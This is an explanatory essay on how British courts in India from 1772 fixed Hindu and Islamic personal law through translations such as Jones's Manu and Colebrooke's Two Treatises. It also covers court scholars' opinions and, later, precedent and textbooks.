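# Colonial codification of Hindu and Islamic law, and what it teaches about AI systems that fix living traditions

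## What were Hindu and Islamic law before 1772, and what did the British change?

Personal law governs marriage, inheritance, adoption and similar matters according to people's religion rather than where they live. In British India it began in Bengal in 1772, when the English East India Company, a trading corporation that had come to rule the province, ordered its new civil courts to apply Hindu law to Hindus and Islamic law to Muslims in disputes about family and religion. British judges continued this practice until independence in 1947, and the states that succeeded British India inherited the resulting law. Lawyers came to call the two bodies of law that developed in these courts Anglo-Hindu law and Anglo-Muhammadan law.

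The Company meant to leave both traditions as it found them, but many historians think it transformed them by writing rules down and enforcing them with state power. Anderson (1996) makes a strong version of this claim in *Islamic Law and the Colonial Encounter in British India*, arguing that British officials perhaps changed Islamic law more by protecting it than by anything else they did. Whether that is right depends on what the British found in 1772, when Indians had a substantial body of law but no fixed code.

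### Hindu law as texts and usage

Dharmashastra is the Sanskrit literature on right conduct. Its subject, dharma, is much wider than law, and one treatise may deal with penance, the duties of kings and the recovery of debts. There are dozens of treatises, of which the Manusmriti, or Laws of Manu, is the most famous. Later scholars wrote commentaries on them, and others compiled digests to reconcile them. Two medieval works mattered most for inheritance, the Dayabhaga in Bengal and the Mitakshara in most of the rest of India. They differ on fundamentals. A son becomes a co-owner of ancestral property at birth under the Mitakshara, but under the Dayabhaga he owns none of it while his father lives.

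A pandit, a scholar of Hindu law, could therefore reach several sound answers to the same question, depending on the works he consulted. Jain (2023), in *Unintended consequences of early British attempts to administer “Gentoo” laws* ("Gentoo" is an old English word for Hindu), counts this among the first things the Company's men failed to understand. She also quotes F. W. Ellis, a civil servant in Madras, who noticed that Indian jurists thought a bare text "of very little use or authority" in deciding cases. They wanted a commentary that applied the old verse to present conditions.

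Hindu law came from custom as well as books. The treatises rank the Veda, the oldest scriptures, first among the sources of dharma, followed by remembered tradition and then the conduct of good people. The Manusmriti adds a fourth source, the satisfaction of one's own conscience. It also requires a king to look into the laws of castes, districts, guilds and families before he settles their disputes. A caste council that decided a marriage case by its own custom, without consulting a Sanskrit text, was therefore acting in line with the treatises.

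Scholars disagree about how closely the texts ever governed real disputes. John Mayne, whose treatise on Hindu law lawyers used for generations, thought the old texts probably reflected how law was administered in practice, at least before Muslim rule. Most later scholars have read them as moral and religious norms that were much more loosely tied to what courts did. The state of learning in Bengal fits the later view. Jain notes that logic was the leading branch of Sanskrit study there, and that dharmashastra studies revived only after the Company had decided to apply Hindu law in its courts.

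Hindus had kept their own laws under Muslim governments, but those governments had never undertaken to enforce them. *Observations on The Law and Constitution of India*, a later British work, drew a partisan conclusion from this, calling Muslim law "the only public written law of India". That understates the role of Hindu institutions, which had managed without the state for centuries, but it does point to what changed in 1772, when a government had to know what Hindu law was.

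### Islamic law and the judge's discretion

Muslims distinguish the sharia, which is God's law, from fiqh, the jurists' human effort to state it. The jurists disagreed, and over time they formed schools, each with its own authorities and methods. Shia Muslims had their own schools, while most Sunni jurists in India belonged to the Hanafi school, named after Abu Hanifa, who died in 767. Even within the Hanafi school, the standard manuals gave his opinion beside those of his two chief pupils, who often disagreed with him.

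Two kinds of specialist applied this learning: muftis, who gave non-binding opinions called fatwas, and qadis, judges whose rulings bound the parties. Anderson argues that neither the Quran nor a manual such as the Hidaya, a twelfth-century Hanafi work widely studied in India, had ever served directly as a rulebook. A qadi of good character who knew the people and the place had to turn the precept into a decision, and Mughal qadis left much to what the historian C. A. Bayly called "the sense of the neighbourhood".

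The existence of several schools also gave judges flexibility. Masud, in *Religion and State in Late Mughal India*, describes a procedure in the Fatawa Ghiyathiyya, a thirteenth-century Indian compilation. If someone asks a Hanafi qadi to annul a marriage that is valid under Hanafi doctrine but invalid under Shafi'i doctrine, the qadi may send the case to a Shafi'i colleague, who annuls the marriage. The judgment then takes effect under the Hanafi qadi's authority. Rulers also appointed judges from outside the majority school. The traveller Ibn Battuta, a Maliki, served as a qadi at Delhi in the fourteenth century, and a Shia jurist held such a post under the emperor Akbar.

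Unlike dharmashastra, Hanafi theory did not treat custom as an independent source of law, though the Hidaya allowed it a role where the texts were silent. By the seventeenth century, Hanafi authorities in India held that a ruler could dismiss an ordinary qadi who departed from the school he had been appointed to follow. Anderson sees no reason to doubt that Mughal officials tried in earnest to enforce the sharia. However, their reach extended only to the Muslim gentry and the merchants of the market towns. Many other communities, including Muslim ones, kept their own institutions and settled disputes with varying deference to the texts.

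### The Fatawa Alamgiri

Before British rule, the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, who reigned from 1658 to 1707, already wanted a tidier law. He thought the opinions of his muftis and qadis were too divided, so he commissioned a collection of the best Hanafi doctrine, named after his title, Alamgir. Ahmed (2025) reports in *Mughals, Ottomans, and the Question of “Codes” in Islamic Legal History* that the chief editor, Shaykh Nizam of Burhanpur, ran a staff of forty to fifty scholars, and each section editor answered to him for errors. They worked from about 1662 to 1672 and cited at least 124 earlier works. Masud puts the cost at about 200,000 rupees.

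The compilers still produced a book of jurists' law. They regularly recorded conflicting opinions side by side, which left judges a choice and is unlikely to have been what the emperor wanted. Masud finds that Aurangzeb never promulgated the Fatawa Alamgiri as a code and that judges had no strict duty to follow it. Aurangzeb also made criminal law on his own authority, under a doctrine called siyasa that lets a ruler act for public order outside the jurists' rules. His 1671 decree on justice departs from the rules in the Fatawa Alamgiri. Under the Fatawa Alamgiri, a proven thief loses a hand, while the decree orders him imprisoned until he repents and executed if he keeps stealing. The decree also allows amputation for grave robbers, whom Hanafi doctrine exempts from it. The scholars finished the Fatawa Alamgiri only in 1672, so these differences don't show that Aurangzeb defied the completed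 book.

Ahmed gives the compilation more weight as an act of state. He calls it a "proto-code" because it had new chapters on court procedure and was meant to make judging more uniform. But he too concludes that it never became the only binding reference on any subject. So the Mughals had compiled law on a large scale and at public expense, but judges could still consult other sources.

### One estate, several answers

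Much depended on whose rules a court applied. For example, a man dies leaving property worth 2,400 rupees after his debts, survived by his widow, their daughter and his full brother.

If he was a Hanafi, his heirs first receive fixed shares set by the Quran. A widow takes one eighth when there is a child, which is 300 rupees, and an only daughter takes half, or 1,200. The remaining 900 goes to the nearest male relative through the male line, here the brother. If he was a Twelver Shia, the widow and daughter start with the same fixed shares, but Shia jurists sort relatives into classes, and anyone in the first class excludes everyone in the second. Because the daughter is in the first class and the brother is in the second, he gets nothing and she also receives the remaining 900, for a total of 2,100.

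If the property was land and the family were Muslim landowners in the Punjab, custom typically overrode both calculations. The widow held the land for her life, and it then passed to the brother. If the man had been a Hindu without sons, the two medieval works on inheritance would have led to two more results.

| Rules applied | Widow | Daughter | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 300 | 1,200 | 900 |
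| Twelver Shia | 300 | 2,100 | Nothing |
| Typical Punjabi landowning custom | Use of the whole for life | Usually no share | The whole after the widow |
| Dayabhaga | Use of the whole for life | Next in line after the widow | Only if nearer heirs fail |
| Mitakshara, if the brothers held the property jointly | Maintenance | Maintenance until marriage | The whole |

The brother's share in the table ranges from nothing to everything. A judge who knows only that the parties are "Hindu" or "Muslim" cannot tell which row applies.

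### What Hastings set up in August 1772

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, the right to collect land revenue and administer civil justice. The Company left most of this work to Indian deputies until 1772, when Warren Hastings became governor and brought the administration under its direct control.

*Warren Hastings in Bengal 1772-1774* (Monckton Jones, 1918) reports that Hastings found ten kinds of judicial officer on paper, and that only two of their courts were of practical use. These courts reached only a short way outside the capital, Murshidabad. Elsewhere people took their complaints to the office of the zamindar, the local landholder and revenue collector. Monckton Jones warmly admired Hastings and worked mainly from the Company's own records, so her account of the courts' collapse is largely his government's own. Community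 bodies settled most disputes without an official court, and Anderson finds that they went on doing so long after 1772.

On 15 August, at Kasimbazar, Hastings and a committee of his council drew up their 37-article Plan for the Administration of Justice. The Bengal government adopted it on 21 August, and *The creation of Anglo-Hindu law* (2012) dates the beginning of Anglo-Hindu law to that day.

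Each district received two courts. The Company's collector, the British head of the district, presided over the civil court (diwani adalat), which heard cases about property, debt, rent, inheritance, marriage and caste. In the criminal court (faujdari adalat), a qadi, a mufti and two maulvis (Muslim scholars) explained the law, and the collector oversaw the proceedings. Calcutta had two higher courts. In one, the governor and two members of his council heard civil appeals. In the other, a chief judge appointed in the name of the nawab, Bengal's nominal ruler, reviewed criminal trials with the help of Muslim jurists, again under British control.

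Much of the plan is practical detail, and some of it is humane. The head revenue farmer of each locality decided property cases under ten rupees, so that poor cultivators did not have to travel. Nobody could revive a grievance more than twelve years old. Every court had to keep full records and send copies to Calcutta. These records allowed a court to look up how it had decided earlier cases, though in 1772 the requirement probably looked like bookkeeping.

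The twenty-third article created personal law. It required the courts to always follow the laws of the Koran for Muslims and those of the "Shaster" (the shastras) for Hindus in suits about "Inheritance, Marriage, Caste, and other religious Usages, or Institutions". Maulvis and Brahmins would attend to explain the law and sign the report.

Jain gives two explanations for why the British applied native law to these subjects and no others. Local jurists may have told the Company that questions of caste and religious institutions belonged to dharmashastra. The legal historian Duncan Derrett pointed instead to England, where church courts dealt with marriage and wills, so an English official would have found it natural to see the same matters as "religious" in Bengal. The two explanations are compatible, but if Derrett is even partly right, the British drew the boundary around native law along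 English lines from the start.

### Two boxes for everybody

Hastings sorted the whole population into Hindus and Muslims. Anderson objects that this scheme ignored the division between Sunni and Shia and the schools within each, and so assumed a single Muslim law that neither Islamic theory nor Indian practice recognised. Anderson also objects that it had no place for the many groups whose religious life drew on both Islam and Hindu traditions. Courts later gave Shia litigants their own rules, which partly corrected the first problem. Jains, Sikhs and Buddhists came under Hindu law.

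When Parliament legislated for the separate royal court at Calcutta in 1781, it chose the defendant's law for cases between a Hindu and a Muslim. The same Act referred to the "Laws and Usages" of each community and also covered contracts, so even British lawmakers did not always draw the boundary where Hastings had.

The words "Koran" and "Shaster" caused a further difficulty. The Quran contains some law, including the fractions in the example above, but it is not a code, and no Hindu book is called "the Shaster". Somebody would have to find the source of law Hastings had named, and his colleagues were poorly equipped to do it. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn quotes a description of the Company's men touring the districts that year, baffled by estate accounts in Persian and unable to master the languages of the old legal texts. They depended on their Indian advisers at first, but soon wanted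 translations.

### Why not English law?

Some of the reasons for the plan were principled. Hastings told the Company's directors in November 1772 that he had adapted his regulations to the people's customs, "adhering, as closely as We were able, to their Ancient Usages and Institutions". In March 1774 he wrote to Lord Mansfield, the English chief justice, to deny that Hindus had lacked written laws and lived under their rulers' whims. That month he also told the directors that Indians "do not require our aid to furnish them with a rule for their conduct".

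He was also answering a rival proposal. Alexander Dow, an army officer and historian, had argued that English law should prevail in Bengal. He reasoned that the Company had conquered the country and that Hindus and Muslims would never submit to each other's laws, so only a third law could keep the peace. Jain lists Dow among the champions of native institutions. Dow did describe Hindu law as having survived Mughal rule undisturbed, but that view is compatible with wanting to replace it. Harry Verelst, a former governor, thought Dow's proposal absurd and wrote that one might as well "transplant the full-grown oak to the banks of the Ganges".

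The Company also had practical reasons to preserve Hindu and Islamic law. Its hold on its territory was still weak, and its officials wanted to give as little offence as they could. Anderson adds that the Company needed revenue from the land without the expense of constant military force, and for this it relied on landed families whose wealth passed by marriage, inheritance and endowment. Preserving their family law helped to keep them in place. It is hard to say how much of this Hastings had in mind, since his letters give the principled reasons, but the arrangement served the Company's practical interests whether or not he intended it to.

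Hastings was open about the limits of his respect for native law. He recommended the digest of Hindu law that his pandits were compiling on the condition that it contained nothing harmful to the government's authority. He was much less patient with Islamic criminal law, which still applied to everyone. The plan itself required that dacoits, members of robber gangs, be executed in their own villages and that the state enslave their families. When qadis refused to pass death sentences for robbery without murder, Hastings proposed in July 1773 to impose the plan's penalties by a general order in the nawab's name, citing the sovereign's customary right to intervene. Aurangzeb had used much the same power, but from a Muslim jurist's point of view, the difference was that a British official now held it.

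### Justice, equity and good conscience

Where neither Hindu nor Islamic law gave an answer, British judges were to decide by "justice, equity and good conscience". Anderson dates this doctrine to 1772, but Monckton Jones's summary of the plan's 37 articles contains nothing like it. The doctrine is more usually attributed to the regulations that Elijah Impey, the chief justice at Calcutta, drafted for the Company's courts in 1781, and the later date seems better for Bengal. The idea was older than either date. India Legal (2024) describes a Company court at Bombay in 1718, with both Indian and English judges, that decided cases by "law, equity and good conscience".

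Although the phrase sounds neutral, judges trained in England did not apply it neutrally. In 1887 the Privy Council, the committee of judges in London that heard final appeals from India, took it to mean the rules of English law so far as they suited Indian society. A British judge could therefore apply English law wherever he thought the religious texts gave no answer. How often that happened depended on how he read the texts and whether he looked for an answer anywhere else.

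### What "codification" means here

The word "codification" has two senses in writing about this history. In the strict sense, it means that a legislature enacts the law on a subject as one systematic statute. By Ahmed's test, a modern code must become the sole binding reference in its area. The Indian Penal Code of 1860, which replaced Islamic criminal law, is a code in this sense. Historians of India also use the word loosely, for the whole process by which translations, digests, textbooks, precedents and individual statutes gave the law a fixed form.

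The British codified Hindu and Muslim personal law only in a loose sense. They passed Acts on particular points, such as the 1856 Act that allowed Hindu widows to remarry, but no legislature under British rule enacted either body of law as a whole. The full codes covered other subjects. According to Anderson, by 1875 codes of British origin had displaced Islamic law on everything except the family and certain dealings in property.

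Freezing a rule means fixing it so that it no longer changes with practice or new interpretation. Codifying a rule does not necessarily freeze it, because a legislature can amend a code the year after passing it. But a judge who thinks he is only reading the law out of an old book cannot amend it, or believes he cannot.

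## How did a few translated books become the law?

In 1772 no European in Calcutta could read Sanskrit, so the Company's judges could not consult Hindu law for themselves. Over the next ninety years, British officials produced seven translations that the courts came to rely on, four for Hindu law and three for Muslim law.

| Published | English work | Source | Route into English |
|---|---|---|---|
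| 1776 | Halhed's *Code of Gentoo Laws* | A new digest by eleven pandits | Sanskrit, spoken Bengali, Persian, English |
| 1791 | Hamilton's Hidaya | Twelfth-century Hanafi manual | Arabic, Persian, English |
| 1792 | Jones's Sirajiyya | Hanafi treatise on inheritance | Arabic, English |
| 1794 | Jones's *Institutes of Hindu Law* | The Manusmriti, with one commentary | Sanskrit, English |
| 1798 | Colebrooke's *Digest of Hindu Law* | A new digest by pandits working for Jones | Sanskrit, English |
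| 1810 | Colebrooke's *Two Treatises* | The Dayabhaga and the Mitakshara on inheritance | Sanskrit, English |
| From 1865 | Baillie's *Digest* | Parts of the Fatawa Alamgiri and of a Shia work | Arabic, English |

### The Gentoo Code

Hastings recruited eleven pandits to compile the first of these books, which they called the Vivadarnavasetu, or "bridge across the sea of litigation". According to Jain, only two of the eleven had written on dharmashastra before the Company chose them. A Bengali Muslim discussed the Sanskrit passages in Bengali with one of the pandits and wrote a Persian version. Nathaniel Halhed, a young Company servant, then translated the Persian into English. The pandits had refused to teach him Sanskrit, so he could not compare the Persian with the original. In his preface, he nevertheless called the Persian literal and assured readers that the pandits had copied out their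 sources "neither adding to, nor diminishing any part of the ancient text".

Cohn's *Law and the Colonial State in India* describes a disagreement among historians about how far Hastings shaped the contents of the Gentoo Code. Derrett thought the pandits worked through a list of topics from Hastings, such as debt, inheritance, boundaries and shares in crops, which he expected to come up in the district courts. Derrett also found that the order of topics matched no known Sanskrit work. Rosane Rocher, who studied Halhed's career, replied that the Sanskrit original was a traditional digest, with excerpts from many authorities and extensive commentary. She thought Derrett had erred by relying on the English translation. If she is right, the pandits did fairly ordinary work for men of their training, and much of what looks odd in the Code came from the translation.

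The code was a poor tool for a judge. William Jones, the judge and linguist who translated the next Hindu law book, read the Sanskrit and called Halhed's version "a translation, in the third degree from the original". Henry Thomas Colebrooke, the Company's best Sanskrit scholar, blamed the intermediate Persian translation. A century later James Nelson, a Madras civil servant, noticed that the code attributed the Mitakshara to "Mirtekhara-Kar". The word is a mangled form of the Sanskrit for "author of the Mitakshara", which Halhed apparently took for a name. The Company's courts used the code until the early nineteenth century, but its most enthusiastic readers were people in Europe who wanted to learn about the Hindus, and French and German translations soon appeared.

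### The Hidaya in English

Hastings also ordered a translation of the Hidaya, a sensible choice because Indian scholars studied it widely. Three maulvis translated the Arabic into Persian, and Charles Hamilton translated the Persian into English. But the Hidaya does not cover inheritance, which the British considered the hardest and most politically important part of Muslim law. Jones filled this gap a year later by translating the Sirajiyya directly from Arabic.

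According to Anderson, these books made little difference at first, because the courts went on asking their maulvis for opinions. As judges began to read the translations for themselves in the nineteenth century, their mistakes mattered more. An 1807 revision corrected errors in the Persian Hidaya, but nobody corrected the English, the version judges read. In 1808, to save money, the government cancelled a plan to translate a wider range of works, including some from outside the Hanafi school.

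The next major translation was Neil Baillie's. For more than half a century before it, a judge who wanted to look up Muslim law in English had one general manual, one short treatise on inheritance, and the textbooks Europeans had based on them. Baillie added an abridgement of the Fatawa Alamgiri and some Shia law. The first English introduction to usul al-fiqh, the methods by which Muslim jurists derive rules from their sources, appeared only in 1911. Before then, judges could read many of the jurists' conclusions but had little help understanding how a jurist might defend one or reach a different one.

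### One Arabic verb

A case about the sale of land shows what a loose translation could lead to. Muslim law gives co-owners and neighbours a right of pre-emption. If a man sells his share of a house to an outsider, his co-owner may take the buyer's place at the same price. In *Sheikh Kudratulla v. Mahini Mohan Shaha*, the Calcutta High Court had to decide whether a Muslim could use this right against a Hindu buyer when the seller was also Muslim.

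Justice Dwarka Nath Mitter thought the answer depended on when the right began. If it burdened the property before the sale, the seller could sell the property only with that burden, and a buyer of any religion was bound by it. If it began with the sale, it was only a claim against the buyer, and Muslim law could not bind a Hindu. Mitter looked in Hamilton's Hidaya and found a passage in which the sale "established" the right. The court decided, by three judges to two, that the Hindu buyer could keep the property.

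The same question reached the High Court at Allahabad in 1885. Syed Mahmood, a judge there and the first Indian Muslim to sit on a High Court, read the passage in Arabic. In *Inayatullah vs Gobind Dayal*, he explained that the verb Hamilton had translated as "established", *tajibo*, is a legal term for becoming obligatory or enforceable. The sale lets the co-owner enforce his right, but the right comes from the connection between the two properties, which exists before any sale. On this reading, the Hindu buyer has to give way. The earlier ruling had already spread to Allahabad, where a bench followed it in 1875.

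We cannot be sure that a mistranslation decided the Calcutta case. Mahmood wrote only that the majority "might possibly" have reached a different conclusion with an accurate text, and he admitted that other passages in Hamilton's version supported the correct reading. Mitter also argued that enforcing pre-emption against a Hindu was unfair, because a Hindu could never claim it for himself under Muslim law.

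Better knowledge of Arabic would not have settled the argument either. Mahmood quotes one commentary that reports, and then rejects, some jurists' view that the sale was the cause of the right. He needed several such commentaries to show which opinion had prevailed, and none of them was available to the Calcutta judges in English. He thought the judges would have decided differently if they could have read them. If he was right, the cancellation of the 1808 programme may have done more harm than Hamilton's choice of word.

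### Jones and Justinian

Jones came to Calcutta in 1783 as a judge of the royal Supreme Court. He had studied Persian and Arabic at Oxford and thought himself too old to learn Sanskrit, but he changed his mind when he saw how bad the existing translations were and how completely he depended on pandits. In August 1786, when two of the court's pandits disagreed, his colleagues had their interpreter collect opinions from others and then turned to Jones, who had by then read several Hindu law books. That year he felt able to settle such disputes himself by consulting the original texts.

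He distrusted Indian scholars before he had met any, and his distrust grew. In 1788 he told Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, that he could not in good conscience decide a case on their written opinion alone if they had the slightest interest in misleading the court. He also complained that pandits sold Hindu law and could "make it at reasonable rates, when they cannot find it ready made".

Jones took his remedy from Roman history. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian ordered a commission under the jurist Tribonian to condense the writings of earlier Roman lawyers into a single Digest, arranged by subject. He gave it the force of law and forbade anyone to write commentaries on it. Jones proposed a similar digest of Hindu and Muslim law on contracts and inheritance, with Cornwallis as "the Justinian of India" and himself, by implication, as Tribonian. He would employ two pandits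 and two maulvis at 200 rupees a month and two copyists at 100. They would follow his plan of books, chapters and sections, collecting the most approved texts under each heading. Cornwallis quickly agreed.

The comparison had a weakness because Justinian was a legislator, so he could choose between conflicting sources or change their wording. Jones claimed only the power to find Hindu law, not to make it, so he had to believe that one correct body of law existed. Cohn notes that this was strange in a man trained in the English common law, which Jones knew had changed with the habits of the English. Jones seems to have assumed that Hindu usages had been fixed since time immemorial. On that assumption, two pandits who gave different answers could not both be right, and the one who was wrong must be ignorant or corrupt.

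Jones also assumed that the oldest text had the highest authority and that later commentary had corrupted it, which explains why he translated Manu. The jurists Ellis knew in Madras believed nearly the opposite.

### Manu and the Calcutta manuscript

Jones published the Manusmriti in 1794 as *Institutes of Hindu Law*, a title that recalls Justinian's textbook, the *Institutes*. He called Manu "not the oldest only, but the holiest" of legislators. He worked from a text that circulated in Calcutta with a commentary by the medieval scholar Kulluka. Nearly every later printed edition reproduced this text, and later translators, including A. C. Burnell in 1884 and Georg Bühler in 1886, also used it. Burnell, a judge and Sanskrit scholar, was confident that the text was very close to the original.

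Until 2005, no one had tried to recover the earliest form of Manu by comparing the surviving manuscripts and recording where they differed. Olivelle did this first, in *Manu's Code Of Law*. His edition draws on fifty-three manuscripts, and Fitzgerald reports in *Old, older, and oldest Dharmasastra* that earlier editors had never used the great majority of them. Olivelle was surprised by how few agreed with Kulluka's version at key points. That version had come to look like the original largely because one edition after another had repeated it.

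We should not exaggerate the differences between the manuscripts. In one verse that ranks virtues, for example, some put compassion and forbearance first, while others put not injuring anyone and speaking the truth first, which would not have changed who inherited a house. A faulty text mattered more to scholars who used Manu to reconstruct ancient India than to litigants, unless courts were deciding cases on Manu's exact words.

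### Colebrooke's Digest

Jones died in 1794 with his digest unfinished. His pandits, led by the senior Bengal scholar Jagannatha Tarkapanchanana, had completed the Sanskrit text, but most of it still had to be translated. Colebrooke, a revenue officer who had begun Sanskrit in order to read Hindu algebra, took over the translation. Rocher and Rocher credit this project with making him the leading expert on Hindu law. They also record that the government wanted the digest to be a foundation for uniform decisions in the courts.

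Colebrooke translated only two of the Sanskrit original's nine sections, those on contracts and succession, according to the Pandit Project, a database of Sanskrit authors and their works. The English Digest left out the treatises' ritual, philosophy and rules of evidence because the British wanted only what they recognised as civil law. Its readers therefore saw a more familiar kind of law book than Jagannatha's sources were.

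Jagannatha, who knew the British were paying him, addressed the sensitive question of who owned the land. He wrote that it belonged to the person who lived on it and used it, and that a king who sold it was selling something he did not own. But he declined to say whether princes who merely collected revenue for a higher power still counted as kings: "From apprehension of offending very great persons, it is not here examined". The Company, as holder of the diwani, fitted that description. Jain takes the passage as a sign that the compilers were trying to satisfy their British patrons, which is plausible, though the rule about land does not obviously favour a government.

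Colebrooke had reservations about the book he had translated. Ellis complained from Madras that it relied too heavily on Bengal's writers, and the next project was partly an attempt to improve on the book.

### How two treatises became two schools

In 1810 Colebrooke, a much better Sanskritist than Jones, published translations of the Dayabhaga and of the Mitakshara on inheritance, both made directly from Sanskrit. His preface was more controversial than the translations. In it he said that Hindus had two standard authorities on inheritance. The Dayabhaga governed Bengal, he wrote, and every other school, from Banaras to the southern tip of India, accepted the Mitakshara as its main basis and rarely departed from it.

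Jain reports that Colebrooke was the first to draw this map, which lawyers later treated as ancient. Dharmashastra had no "schools of law" before him, but Islamic law did, and that may have given him the idea. It is uncertain whether people were following the Dayabhaga even in Bengal when he translated it. Burnell called the schools foreign to the original texts. Nelson wondered how Colebrooke could know what people accepted in distant regions he had never visited. He doubted that anyone in the Madras Presidency, apart from some pleaders and others familiar with the High Court, had ever heard of the Mitakshara as a law book. Nelson had not surveyed the matter either, so his generalization is no better founded than Colebrooke's.

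The government sent copies of *Two Treatises* to every civil court in the Bengal Presidency. Young men training for the Company's civil service studied it, and courts went on using it until the Hindu Succession Act of 1956. Its use probably made Colebrooke's map more accurate over time. A judge who had learned that the Mitakshara governed a district would decide inheritance cases there by that text, and families with property at stake would have to plan for this even if earlier generations had followed a different custom.

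### Did the British make Manu the law?

People often say that the British ruled Hindus by the Laws of Manu. Jones's fame lent support to the idea. His monument in St Paul's Cathedral shows him in a toga, leaning on two volumes that visitors understood to be Manu. There is also some legal evidence. According to Canopy Forum, an online publication on law and religion, textbook writers and judges used a hierarchy of sources that included digests and commentaries but put the ancient treatises first, with Manu the most important of them.

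Judges found Manu hard to use when deciding cases. One passage makes marriage binding until death, while another lets a man abandon a bride whose family deceived him. Judges needed a commentary to reconcile the verses, but the one that most of India's courts relied on, the Mitakshara, explains the treatise of another sage, Yajnavalkya, rather than Manu's.

Inheritance is a good test of whether Manu was the law, because the books disagree. Suppose a man who held his property separately from his relatives dies without a son. Manu gives the estate to his father or his brothers. Yajnavalkya puts the widow first, then the daughters. The Mitakshara discusses Manu's verse at length and still gives the estate to the widow. The British courts also gave it to her, contrary to Manu, though they limited what she could do with it.

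In an 1868 adoption case from Ramnad, in southern India, the Privy Council told judges to focus more on what the district's school of Hindu law had accepted than on what followed from the earliest authorities. A judge who followed that instruction would consult Colebrooke's translations, or textbooks such as Thomas Strange's, well before Jones's translation of Manu.

So the popular claim is mostly wrong about judgments on inheritance. Judges still read Manu's verses, since the commentators quote him constantly, but they read them one at a time and with an interpretation attached. On marriage and caste, where judges had no translations as useful as Colebrooke's pair, a verse without commentary may have carried more weight. Jones's translation undoubtedly gave Manu a public standing as *the* Hindu lawgiver. Nelson doubted that anyone in Madura or Tanjore had even suspected, before Jones, that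 such a person existed.

### What the translators wanted

The translations addressed a practical problem, though some critics made the translators look foolish. The Company's courts were already deciding people's inheritances, and a judge who could not read the law had to either accept his adviser's account of it or overrule him by guesswork. The losing party had little chance of showing that the adviser was wrong. Anderson accepts that there were real questions about the honesty of some court maulvis, perhaps because the Company paid them badly, but he thinks most of the suspicion came from ordinary differences of legal opinion.

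Jones wanted the courts' decrees to follow Hindu and Muslim law rather than his own preferences. He told Edmund Burke, the Company's leading critic in Parliament, that even a system of liberty would be tyranny if rulers forced it on a people attached to other habits. He also wanted the courts to retain their Indian advisers, on salaries high enough to keep them honest. His plan for the Digest was more careful than anything Halhed had attempted. Each extract was to cite its author, chapter and verse, with the original on the facing page, so that a reader who knew Sanskrit or Arabic could challenge the translation.

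A judge who checked a pandit's opinion against the English books would have caught an invented rule. But with only those books, he had little way to tell a dishonest pandit from an honest one who relied on an untranslated commentary or on the practice of his own district.

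## How did precedent replace the courts' Hindu and Muslim scholars?

For most of a century after 1772, a British judge who was unsure about Hindu or Islamic law could ask the pandit or maulvi attached to his court. By 1900, judges looked for an earlier judgment instead. Guenther (2004), in *Syed Mahmood and the Transformation of Muslim Law in British India*, quotes a letter home from David Anderson, a young Company official judging cases at Murshidabad in 1772. Anderson told his parents that the job needed less knowledge than they might imagine, because he had "3 or 4 learned men" to explain the law. He used his own notions of fairness only when they found no law.

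### Asking the court's scholar

The judge heard the evidence and formed a view of the facts. He then asked the scholar a general question that left out names and most of the circumstances. The scholar gave an opinion, and the judge applied it to the dispute.

The historian Anderson thinks this procedure made the law rigid, because the judge applied the scholar's answer to facts the scholar had never weighed. Suppose a Muslim man gives his house to his son but goes on living in it until he dies, and his other heirs then claim it. The judge asks the maulvi whether a gift is valid if the giver never hands the property over. The maulvi correctly answers that it is not, since Hanafi law requires delivery. But if the son was a small child at the time, the gift is valid, because a father holds property on a young child's behalf. A judge who left the son's age out of the question would follow the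 maulvi's answer and wrongly reject the gift.

Before British rule, muftis already answered on the facts as the questioner stated them, and left the qadi to find out what had really happened. A qadi had studied the same books as the mufti and could notice when a question left something out, but the British judges who later used the answers usually could not. Abur Hussain, a writer of the 1930s whom Anderson quotes, said that the early judges applied the law "mechanically to the causes before them", relying on what was practically third-hand information.

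In criminal trials the government went further. It kept the scholars' fatwa as part of the trial but settled its content in advance by making them rule on hypothetical facts. Under Islamic law the relatives of a murdered man may demand the killer's death, but they may also pardon him or accept money. British governors thought too many murderers escaped this way. Guenther cites a regulation that required the judge to ask the scholars what the penalty would be if every heir had come to court and demanded the killer's death, whether or not any had. When the witnesses were not Muslim, the scholars had to say how they would have ruled if the witnesses had been Muslim.

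### Why the scholars disagreed

Judges wanted one answer to each question, and the scholars often gave them several. When William Jones translated the treatise on inheritance, he similarly complained that in a maulvi's commentary he often could not separate "what is fixed law from what is merely his own opinion". Guenther replies that the law consisted of the jurists' opinions and arguments.

Honest scholars could disagree about the law, for example about dower, the sum a Muslim husband promises his wife when they marry. If he has not paid it, can she refuse to live with him after they have consummated the marriage? Abu Hanifa thought she could, but his two chief pupils, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, thought she could not. Jurists also disagreed about which view a judge should follow. The twelfth-century jurist Ibn Maza told judges to follow Abu Hanifa, while other authorities let them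 choose whichever view suited changed conditions. Two learned maulvis could therefore send a court opposite answers, each supported by good texts.

Like Jones, Richard Clarke blamed the scholars for such conflicts. Clarke, who summarised the Company's regulations for a parliamentary committee in 1832, wrote that the government had repeatedly extended the judges' power to control and modify fatwas because the Muslim law officers were inconsistent.

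Some scholars probably took bribes, since their pay was low and their opinions could decide who inherited an estate. But the best-known accusations, such as Jones's, are general complaints about the whole profession. The British judges had conflicts of interest too. David Anderson's letter also mentions a gold-thread workshop in Murshidabad that earned him 300 to 400 rupees a month, at least one and a half times what Jones later proposed to pay a pandit. He added that judging cases gave him "a Considerable Influence in this part of the Country".

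### From opinions to textbooks

In the 1820s British judges began to publish what the scholars had told them. Sir Francis Macnaghten, a judge of the royal court at Calcutta, published *Considerations on the Hindoo Law, as it is current in Bengal* in 1824. On the title page he put a Latin maxim that servitude is miserable where the law is vague or uncertain. At first he meant to include only the few principles that practice or common consent seemed to have turned "into axioms".

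His son William, who worked in the Company's courts, published a more influential book on Muslim law in 1825. It opens with a statement of principles. To write it, he drew first on his own experience as a judge, then consulted living scholars, and used books only to check them. The much longer second part prints opinions that muftis and qadis had given in real cases, in their original question-and-answer form. He did the same for Hindu law in *Principles and precedents of Hindu law* (1828–29).

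Sir Thomas Strange, a former chief justice at Madras, did similar work for the south in *Elements of Hindu Law* (1825). His second volume reproduces pandits' opinions, with comments by Colebrooke and Ellis.

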